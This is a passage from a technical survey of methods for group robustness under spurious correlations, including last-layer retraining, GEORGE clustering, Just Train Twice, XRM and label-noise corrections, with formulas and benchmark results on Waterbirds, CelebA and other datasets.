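so the badly predicted example counts about 30 times as much. With $\gamma=0$ they count equally, and only the balancing of the classes remains. Mislabelled examples also tend to get low probabilities, so a high $\gamma$ gives them more influence too.

The formula gives more weight to examples from rare groups because the network does worse on them in held-out data. On its own training data, the network would assign nearly full probability to the correct class for almost every example, so the weights within a class would be almost equal. On Waterbirds with $\gamma=4.4$, each of the four groups received between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training images range from 1.2% to 73%.

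A second term in the loss keeps the new layer close to the old one, which limits overfitting and protects accuracy on the large groups. Refitting takes less than a minute once the developer has stored the features. Qiu and colleagues still used a validation set with group labels to choose $\gamma$ and the strength of the second term.

### Why retraining helps

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had also reported gains from retraining the last layer on held-out data with the same group imbalance as the training set. They called this a "free lunch". The result was surprising because the held-out data contains the same shortcut the network learned in training.

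In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and two colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer works. They first suspected neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so the original last layer would work well for them but poorly for small groups. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed. A new layer fitted to them by gradient descent would move towards the boundary with the widest margin, which under some conditions is also the best one for the group with the lowest accuracy.

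To measure collapse, the team compared the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class averages, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is a generalised inverse. This number approaches zero as the features collapse. An exact calculation for Waterbirds would have needed about 150 GiB of memory, so the team used an estimate based on random vectors, which needed about 2 MiB. The number fell early in training and then levelled off. It did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was of similar size for training and held-out examples.

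The margin explanation failed as well. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the new layer had not reached the widest-margin boundary. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with a correlation below 0.3 on Waterbirds, near zero on CivilComments and at most about 0.5 on the other two datasets.

The team then varied the group balance directly, making the small groups 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as large as the big ones. They set this ratio separately for the network's training data and the held-out set, and kept the amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out data. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to do worse when the held-out set was less balanced.

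A retrained last layer also had about the same WGA as an ERM network trained on equally balanced data. The two WGAs rose and fell together as the balance changed, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA. The same experiments with a different type of network, a Swin transformer, gave matching results on both image datasets.

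These findings explain most of the apparent gain from last-layer retraining. When the data kept its natural proportions, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy (WGA) or left it within one standard deviation of ERM. The original networks for CelebA and CivilComments had been trained with class upsampling, which can make WGA collapse on those datasets, so retraining started from a weak model. For Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, whose groups are far better balanced than those in the training set. Automatic feature reweighting improves the balance through its weights.

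Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) report results that fit this account in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*. They refitted the last layer on CelebA's validation set, which has the same group proportions as the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 43.3% without balancing and 80.7% when they subsampled the groups to equal size.

Retraining the last layer on class-balanced data takes little compute and can still restore worst-group accuracy (WGA) after it has collapsed. It brought one CelebA network, whose WGA had collapsed under class upweighting, to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM network. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, ERM did better than every version of retraining that *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* compared.

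### How much balance is necessary?

A developer can balance a held-out set by subsampling or by reweighting. Welfert and colleagues proved that the two lead to the same solution when data is unlimited. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the data and there are four groups, reweighting multiplies its loss $L_g$ by $1/(4\pi_g)$, and the total becomes

$$\sum_g \pi_g\cdot\frac{1}{4\pi_g}\,L_g=\frac14\sum_g L_g,$$

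which is the expected loss after subsampling. With very few examples, subsampling did worse in their simulations, probably because it throws data away. On real images, with a strong L1 penalty, reweighting gave a WGA of 90.0% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on CelebA, compared with 90.1% and 80.7% for subsampling.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger difference on CelebA. Drawing from each group equally often gave 67.7%, and subsampling gave 88.3%. But they used a different fitting procedure for each, so the sampling may not explain the whole gap.

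In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the groups need to be equal in size. They modelled each group's features as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster and calculated adjusted accuracy for 117,649 different mixes of four groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%.

They then trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, and again many unequal mixes did as well as equal groups. Some of the 343 would score higher by luck, so they repeated the best ones with three random seeds. On their version of Waterbirds, the repeated mixes averaged between 95.4% and 96.5%, compared with 95.3% for equal groups in a single run.

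The same model can be used to calculate which change to the mix should raise adjusted accuracy fastest. Pan and colleagues applied this to last-layer retraining by changing the group shares in the held-out set while keeping its total size fixed. On Waterbirds and CelebA, deep feature reweighting kept its WGA with unequal groups, and automatic feature reweighting kept or improved its WGA. When examples from a rare group are expensive to collect or label, a developer may therefore be able to use fewer of them than exact balance requires and fill the remaining places from other groups. These runs also give a rough idea of how much group labels in the held-out set help. With the original mixes on CelebA, WGA was 87.5% for deep feature reweighting and 80.7% for automatic feature reweighting.

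The team also tested the calculation on whole networks, starting from three very uneven mixes on each of the four datasets. In all 12 cases, WGA rose more than it did when they moved towards equal groups. They had chosen mixes for which the theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The calculation also depends on how easily the features separate the classes and the second attribute. Pan and colleagues estimated this from accuracy on each group in the test data, so a developer would first need some labelled examples from every group.

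Making a very uneven held-out set more balanced can help, but the groups don't need to be exactly equal in size. On MultiNLI, Hill's team even saw worst-group accuracy fall as the groups approached equal size. They explained this by citing earlier work, which showed that the best mix for that dataset contains more examples from the large groups.

### When the features are missing

Last-layer retraining fails when the features don't encode the information needed to classify a group's examples. Kirichenko and colleagues produced this failure with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network relied on the digit alone and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Fitting a new last layer to balanced groups gave results comparable to the 61.4% they got from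 a network trained only on the digits, where guessing would give 50%.

When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images instead, a new last layer came close to the best accuracy possible for the task. Making the bottom half easier to classify, by using a handwritten 7 or 9, also helped. The new layer then reached 99% accuracy even though the shortcut had worked on every training image.

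Too little training data can have the same effect. A network trained on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining had a WGA of 6.9%. Deep feature reweighting raised this to 53.9%, far below the 92.9% it reached with pretraining. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, the method reached 85.0% without pretraining.

The features can also be only partly adequate. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of them by shape. Retraining its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

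Changing more of the network may help in such cases, but a small balanced set may not be enough to train it. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation images, WGA on Waterbirds was only 35.6%. *Mind the GAP* had more success by starting from a trained network.

For pneumothorax, a developer could refit the last layer on equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain, both among patients with the condition and among those without it. If the model still misses many undrained cases, and adding more held-out X-rays does not help, the features probably lack the information needed to detect those cases, at least in a form a linear layer can use.

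## Can clustering reveal groups that nobody labelled?

Deep feature reweighting needs only a small labelled set, but somebody still has to know which attribute to label. When nobody does, the network's features may help. Images with similar features lie close together, so a class with hidden subclasses may form several clumps. GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, therefore clusters the features within each class. It then trains a new network using the clusters as pseudo-groups, meaning group assignments guessed by an algorithm.

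### How GEORGE works

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the class labels.
2. Compute the features of every example and compress them to one or two numbers.
3. Cluster each class separately. Try between 2 and 10 clusters and keep the number that gives the best silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five smaller ones, and keep only those that pass a filter.
5. Train a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups, and save the version with the highest validation accuracy on its worst cluster.

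The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. If an example's average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 when the cluster is compact and well separated.

Sohoni and colleagues added the splitting step because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare groups on which the network performed poorly. The step keeps a smaller cluster if it is not tiny and its examples score higher than they did in the original cluster. Otherwise, its examples stay in the original cluster.

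GEORGE compresses the features in one of two ways. One uses UMAP, an algorithm that draws a low-dimensional map on which close neighbours stay close. The other keeps only the example's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, a single number that shows how far the example lies on the right or wrong side. The team used this second method for Waterbirds and CelebA and skipped the splitting step, so on these two datasets GEORGE mostly sorts the examples in each class by how badly the first network classified them.

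### Why an accuracy gap helps

If two groups in a class had the same distribution of features, the last layer would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their features differ. Suppose two groups are equally large and the network is right on 90% of one and 60% of the other. Separating its mistakes from its correct answers then gives a set of mistakes that is 80% from the weaker group.

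The separation is much less clean when the weaker group is rare. If it makes up a share $\pi$ of the class, its share of the mistakes is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-a_{\text{weak}})}{\pi\,(1-a_{\text{weak}})+(1-\pi)(1-a_{\text{strong}})},$$

where $a_{\text{weak}}$ and $a_{\text{strong}}$ are the two accuracies. With the same accuracies and $\pi=0.05$, this comes to 17%. That is more than three times the group's share of the class, but most of the mistakes still belong to the common group.

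The gap must also exist in the training data that the developer clusters, but ordinary ERM leaves almost no gap there. Sohoni and colleagues used a strongly regularised network in the first step for Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that this pushed the examples further apart.

### The Gaussian guarantee

Sohoni and colleagues also proved that estimated groups can, under strong assumptions, work about as well as true ones. They assume that the features of each group follow a different Gaussian distribution. Where two Gaussians overlap, nobody can tell which group an example came from, but the loss of each group can still be estimated. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the density of group $c$ at features $x$, and $p(x\mid y)$ the density of the whole class. Multiplying the loss $\ell(x)$ of each example by the ratio of the two densities gives an expected value over the class of

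$$\int p(x\mid y)\,\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid y)}\,\ell(x)\,dx=\int p(x\mid c)\,\ell(x)\,dx,$$

which is the expected loss of group $c$.

In practice the developer has to estimate the densities from $n$ examples. For Gaussian mixtures, the estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and the theorem shows that the final model's worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at about the same rate. Knowing the true labels would not improve that rate. But the bound on the error grows as the smallest group shrinks, so rare groups need better estimates.

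The theorem's guarantee applies to an idealised version of GEORGE. It assumes the developer already has features in which the groups are Gaussian. It also covers weighted cluster assignments, whereas GEORGE puts each example in a single cluster because that worked better in early tests.

### Results and the precision of the clusters

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, averaged over ten runs, and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, averaged over five. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. Group DRO, which used the true group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on CelebA, so GEORGE achieved only about a quarter of group DRO's improvement there.

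Even that quarter may have little to do with the clusters. As controls, the team ran group DRO with whole classes as groups, and with random groups of the same sizes as the true ones. They report that GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with these controls.

WGA on CelebA rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels, when they clustered features from a different network, BiT. Overall accuracy was 91.5%. BiT is a ResNet-50 pretrained on a very large collection of images.

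The quality of the clusters helps explain the difference. Precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the group in question, and recall is the share of the group that ends up in the cluster. The table gives the precision and recall that the best-matching cluster reached in every run.

| Group | Features | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | ERM network | 5% | 19% | 91% |
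| Landbirds on water | ERM network | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | ERM network | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men | BiT | 6% | 93% | 68% |

At these levels, the ERM features put about 1,220 of the 1,387 blond men in a cluster of about 8,700 images, mostly of women. The BiT features put only about 940 blond men in a cluster, but that cluster had only about 1,000 images. Group DRO can only raise the weight of a whole cluster, so with the ERM features most of the extra weight went to blond women. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) identifies this as a general weakness of group DRO when the groups are imperfect, and proposes adjusting the weights of individual examples within each group as well.

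BiT features did worse than the ERM network's own features on the other datasets. In one, the task was to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, and the team had removed 95% of the 8s. GEORGE's default version raised WGA on this dataset from 93.9% to 95.7%, but clusters of BiT features never isolated the 8s.

Waterbirds showed a large gain despite low precision, but the gain depended partly on the validation set. Sohoni and colleagues had weighted the validation images to match the skewed proportions of the training set. Without those weights, the rare groups counted for more in each cluster's accuracy. Using these cluster accuracies to choose a version of the network gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 83.8% when using the true groups.

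Developers can also use clusters to detect a problem with a model, even if refitting does not fix it. The ERM network's average accuracy on CelebA was 95.7%, but its accuracy was 56.7% on the worst cluster and 33.9% on the worst BiT cluster. Its true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%.

### A shortcut in skin-lesion images

The most useful discovery came from ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs that a model must classify as benign or malignant. About 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which is unrelated to the lesion and makes those images easy to classify. GEORGE almost perfectly separated the images with patches from those without.

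In 70% of runs, the clustering also split the benign images without patches in two. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Doctors had also found these cases difficult. The ERM network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the only benign images counted were those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were those of lesions that had needed a biopsy. A clinic that relied on the overall figure would overestimate how well the model performs on difficult lesions.

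Refitting hardly helped. GEORGE's AUC was 0.912 for images without patches, slightly worse than before, and 0.876 for the biopsy cases. Group DRO with the true patch labels did no better, and it barely reduced even the training loss on images without patches. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these cases are inherently hard, at least for this network.

Later methods have not produced a clear improvement either. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, compared nine methods on ISIC, including ERM and their own. None exceeded ERM's AUC on the biopsy cases by more than 0.005, which is within the variation between runs.

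### Clustering explanation heatmaps

A network's features describe many details that don't affect its prediction, and clusters may form around those details. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) therefore clusters heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. To make a heatmap, it passes the network's output score backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons according to their contributions until every pixel has a share. It then shrinks the heatmaps and clusters those from all classes together. Each combination of cluster and class label becomes a pseudo-group, so two clusters and two classes give four pseudo-groups.

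They then retrain only the last layer, using deep feature reweighting with the pseudo-groups in place of true labels. For comparison, they also do the same retraining with ordinary feature clusters. The table gives WGA in per cent, and its last row shows the results Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with true labels.

| Pseudo-groups | Refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | None | 76.8 | 41.1 |
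| Feature clusters (GEORGE) | Group DRO | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Feature clusters | Last layer | 91.7 | 83.3 |
| Heatmap clusters | Last layer | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| True groups | Last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Clustering heatmaps instead of features added only about one point. The large gain came when the refitting method changed, which also meant using the validation images instead of the training images. On Waterbirds, this makes the task almost trivial, because the validation backgrounds are already balanced and even random clusters would produce balanced groups. The CelebA result is better evidence for clustering, because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men. Garg and colleagues timed GEORGE and ExMap on CelebA using the same type of processor, and found that GEORGE took 337 minutes and ExMap took 70.

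Heatmaps have a clearer advantage when the data contains two shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a set of composite images, the model must tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object are spuriously correlated with the class. When both were unusual for the class, the ERM network's accuracy was 69.0 points below its average. This gap fell to 63.4 points with feature clusters, 30.7 with heatmap clusters and 14.2 with true labels.

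Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the Waterbirds models with the backgrounds removed. Average accuracy was 78.5% with heatmap clusters, 73.2% with feature clusters and 44.2% with ERM. The ERM result is hard to reconcile with the grey-background test of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which ERM did far better. How the background is removed may matter as much as the choice of clusters.

### Comparing examples with class averages

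*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that needs no clustering algorithm. It averages the features of each class to get that class's centre, then finds the centre nearest to each example. Examples nearer to another class's centre than to their own form the minority pseudo-group of their class, and the rest form the majority.

Their theory shows when this works. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each example has one real feature equal to $y$ and one spurious feature equal to $Ba$. The attribute $a$ matches the label with probability $\rho$, and $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature. The two class centres are then at $((2\rho-1)B,\,1)$ and the opposite point. An example of class 1 with the wrong attribute is at $(-B,\,1)$, and it lies nearer to the other class's centre exactly when

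$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

The spurious feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the real one ($B>1.05$) if the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, but more than twice as strong ($B>2.24$) if it matches 60% of the time. Below the threshold, the minority pseudo-group is empty and the method cannot work. Li and colleagues name weak spurious features as the method's main limitation.

Next, they average the centres of the two pseudo-groups, giving both equal weight. In the example, the spurious values $B$ and $-B$ cancel, leaving only the real feature. They then learn a rescaling of the features that pulls every example towards this corrected centre, and fit a new last layer to equal numbers of examples from each pseudo-group. Once the features are stored, both steps take seconds.

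Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on MultiNLI. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% that group DRO reached with true group labels, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. On CivilComments, the method reached 79.5%, almost ten points above the compared methods that used true labels. A lead over methods that used true labels is surprising and needs replication.

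These results also rely on validation images, so the Waterbirds figure benefits from the balanced backgrounds. When Li and colleagues learned the rescaling with random groups instead of pseudo-groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 74.0%. They explain that random groups give a biased centre, which is odd if the backgrounds were already balanced.

### What clustering needs in order to work

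Clustering can only find groups that are separated in the network's features, and which groups are separated depends on the type of network. Sohoni and colleagues found that on the handwritten digits, a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, clearly separated the digits within each class, but a network made only of fully connected layers did not.

Choosing between sets of features is harder, because compact clusters may not match the groups that matter. BiT features had lower silhouette scores than the ERM network's features on every dataset, including CelebA, where they gave much better results, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected them. A small set of examples with true group labels would have shown which clusters matched the groups, but labelling those examples requires knowing at least some of the groups in advance.

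The number of clusters matters too. WGA on the digits was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. Too few clusters can hide a rare group inside a common one, and too many break the data into meaningless fragments.

The class labels must also be reasonably clean, since mislabelled examples can form a separate cluster. In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, GEORGE still improved on ERM as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had members. This condition is strict for rare groups. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of their dataset, so a few dozen wrong labels would violate it.

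## Can a model's own mistakes stand in for group labels?

On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE mostly sorted examples by how badly the first network had classified them. Several other methods skip the clustering and use the mistakes directly. A network that classifies birds by their background will get most waterbirds on water right and most waterbirds on land wrong, so its mistakes should include many images from the rare groups.

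How many depends on how closely the network follows the shortcut. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share $\rho$ of the training images, and the network's answer follows the background with probability $1-\epsilon$. It then misclassifies a share $\epsilon$ of the majority images, where the background points to the right answer, and a share $1-\epsilon$ of the minority images, where it points to the wrong one. The formula given earlier for a weaker group's share of the mistakes, which follows from Bayes' rule, then becomes

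$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, Garg and colleagues calculate that about 72% of the network's mistakes would come from the minority. In a set of 1,000 images, the network would misclassify 19 of the 950 majority images and 49 of the 50 minority images, for a total of 68 mistakes.

The share falls quickly as the network departs from the shortcut, to 50% at $\epsilon=0.05$ and 32% at $\epsilon=0.10$. *NeuronTune* (2025) shows a related result in a simplified mathematical model, where more than half of a class's misclassified examples lack the spurious attribute, provided that the attribute accompanies over three quarters of the class and is much less noisy than the real feature. A network that has partly learned to recognise birds is therefore less useful for this purpose than one that relies only on backgrounds, and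 much of the work on these methods goes into producing a network that relies heavily on the shortcut.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version, known as JTT:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of these examples to the training set, so that each appears $\lambda$ times.
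4. Train a new network on the enlarged set with ERM.

With $\lambda=20$, the 49 misclassified minority images in the example above count as 980, and the one that the network got right brings the minority total to 981. The whole set now counts as 2,292 images, so the minority's share rises from 5% to about 43%.

The first network has to stop training early, while it still makes mistakes on the training data. On Waterbirds, WGA was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes and lower with fewer or more. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and $\lambda$ using a validation set with group labels. The table gives WGA in per cent.

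| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It closed about half the gap on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments, although balancing the classes alone did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. Automatic feature reweighting also uses the model's mistakes, but grades them by degree.

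The real error sets were less pure than the formula suggests. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Landbirds on water made up roughly 27%. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut works. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class.

These apparent false alarms were useful. When the team removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, WGA was 86.0%. The benefit depended on how much extra weight each group received, and part of it came from balancing the classes.

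JTT also works better if the error set stays the same during the second round of training. Recomputing it every 10 passes lowered WGA on Waterbirds to 77.1%, while recomputing it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. An older method, CVaR DRO, focuses at every step on the examples with the highest current loss. Its WGA was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, where the examples it selected included only 13% of the blond men.

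### Splitting the data against a reference network

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), use the first network to divide the training data into two "environments". Let $\Phi(x)$ be the network's output for an input $x$. If the network relies on a feature that works everywhere, a given output $h$ should go with the same mix of labels $y$ in both environments:

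$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_2].$$

EIIL searches for the division that violates this equation most. For a network that relies only on backgrounds, that division puts the images whose background matches the bird in one environment and the rest in the other. The output "water" then always corresponds to a waterbird in the first environment and never in the second. To find this division, EIIL gives every example a probability of belonging to each environment and adjusts these probabilities step by step to increase the violation. Group DRO then trains a new network using the two environments.

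On Waterbirds, WGA rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true labels. Reference networks that had not finished training worked better. On CivilComments, which has about 269,000 training comments, Creager and colleagues used a faster method of dividing the data, which put the reference network's mistakes in one environment and its correct answers in the other. WGA rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with true labels.

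### Mistakes on held-out data

JTT and EIIL both depend on when the first network stops training. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by collecting a network's mistakes on examples it has not trained on. The method splits the training data randomly into halves and trains a "twin" network on each. A twin cannot have memorised the other half, so its mistakes there remain visible however long training lasts.

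Ordinary twins would still get many minority examples right, so XRM pushes them further towards the shortcut. When a twin misclassifies a held-out example, the method may replace that example's label with the wrong prediction, and the other twin then trains on the new label. If the prediction has probability $p$ and there are $K$ classes, the chance of a replacement is

$$\frac{p-1/K}{1-1/K}.$$

With two classes, a mistake made with 95% confidence has a 90% chance of changing the example's label, compared with 20% for a mistake made with 60% confidence. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber, because each twin learns the other's confident mistakes. They choose the training settings that change the most labels. After training, an example joins the minority pseudo-group of its class if either twin disagrees with its original label. The same rule assigns pseudo-groups to the validation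 set, so the method needs no group labels for tuning.

Group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy (WGA) with XRM's pseudo-groups and 80.5% with human labels across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Errors in the pseudo-groups hurt other refitting methods more. With subsampling, for example, WGA on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's pseudo-groups and 71.1% with human labels.

### Keeping the split in the finished model

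Most of these methods discard the pseudo-groups after training, but the neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues keep them as part of the classifier. The network first trains for one to three passes over the data. The method then splits each class into an easy branch of examples the network got right and a hard branch of examples it got wrong. The branches become the new labels, and the network trains again with a separate output for each. A third round can split the branches further. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives the predicted class and suggests whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class.

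The table shows the percentage of each rare group that ended up in the hard branch of its own class after one split, and the finished model's WGA, also as a percentage.

| Dataset | Rare group | Captured by hard branch | WGA, ERM | WGA, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 82.2 | 63.3 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 74.4 | 63.3 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 73.3 | 40.3 | 86.1 |
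| Handwritten digits | Digit 8 | 71.4 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Coloured digits | Digits in an unusual colour | 83.7 | 0.0 | 72.9 |

The first round is meant to produce a poor classifier, and its worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds was only 18.6%. The second round raised this to 87.8%. A third round did not help on Waterbirds, and it lowered WGA on CelebA from 86.1% to 82.0%.

A hard branch can capture most of the group it is meant to isolate and still contain many examples from other groups. About 92% of landbirds on land stayed in their easy branch, but in data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, the other 8% would outnumber all the landbirds on water.

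Garg and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for keeping separate outputs. In a simple model with one real and one spurious feature, a single linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least 15.9%, while two specialists, one for examples whose background matches the bird and one for examples whose background doesn't, would each have an error of 1.3%. But the second specialist achieves this by treating water as a sign of a landbird, and choosing the right specialist requires already knowing whether the background matches the bird. When all four groups are equally common, the background in this model carries no information about the class, so no classifier can have an average error below 15.9%, and its worst-group error is at least as high as its average. The case for separate outputs therefore depends on the experiments and on the extra information these outputs give the user.

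### Testing for fragile predictions

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identifies minority images by blurring every training image and checking whether a fully trained network's predicted class changes. Kumar reasons that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorises minority images individually, so its predictions for them change more easily.

On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 images it flagged, 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network, sampling equally from the four resulting pseudo-groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the same procedure with true group labels.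 The method doesn't require group labels or a stopping point.

The results for the individual groups suggest that false alarms do more harm than Kumar argues. About half of the flagged waterbirds were true minority images, and accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23.5 points, compared with 28.5 points with true labels. Only about a third of the flagged landbirds were true minority images, and accuracy on landbirds on water rose by 3.2 points out of a possible 11.9.

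These results come from a single run on one dataset with one strength of blur. The choice of blur may matter a lot, because it removes fine detail and preserves broad areas of colour. On Waterbirds, blurring obscures the bird more than the background. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a chest drain, blurring might instead change the predictions that depend on the shortcut and flag the majority group.

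### Mislabelled examples look like minority examples

When an image has the wrong label, a correct prediction counts as a mistake. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the network still follows the background 98% of the time. It now disagrees with the label on about 154 images, of which about 93 are mislabelled and only 44 are correctly labelled minority images. If each mistake is counted 20 times, the wrong labels among the majority images carry about 1.6 times as much weight as the right ones, so the second network could learn to give the opposite answer.

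*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) reports a similar result when labels are flipped at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in per cent and includes END, the paper's own method.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds: ERM | JTT | END | CelebA: ERM | JTT | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 84.6 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
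| 10% | 64.8 | 56.5 | 84.2 | 47.7 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| 20% | 64.9 | 6.0 | 83.2 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 81.1 |
| 30% | 62.9 | 2.7 | 81.8 | 48.5 | 15.1 | 77.8 |

JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5% at 20% noise, far below the 50% expected from guessing. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that JTT also did poorly on MultiNLI, even with little noise.

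END selects examples by the network's uncertainty instead of its mistakes. A waterbird on water that is mislabelled "landbird" still looks like a typical waterbird, so the network should be confident about it. A waterbird on land gives conflicting evidence, so the network should be unsure. The uncertainty measure doesn't use the label, but wrong labels can still affect the network during training. Oh and colleagues therefore use a loss that discourages memorising wrong labels, penalise overconfidence and average the predictions of several versions of the network.

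A loss that resists label noise isn't enough if the method still selects the examples a model misclassifies. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a network ignoring the wrong labels will disagree with them, which puts those examples in the error set. They first replace each label with the majority label among the examples with the most similar features, then collect the mistakes and refit the last layer.

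This correction works less well when the noise affects the whole training process. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.0% with no added noise to 68.9% with 30% of labels flipped. Automatic feature reweighting fell from 88.3% to 52.9%, and even group DRO with true group labels fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, because mislabelled examples raise the loss that group DRO tries to reduce.

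Noise confined to the rare groups hurt the correction method even more. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, its WGA on Waterbirds dropped from 88.1% to 7.5%. When most waterbirds on land have the wrong label, a vote among similar images keeps the error. This kind of noise is plausible because the cases annotators get wrong are often unusual ones.

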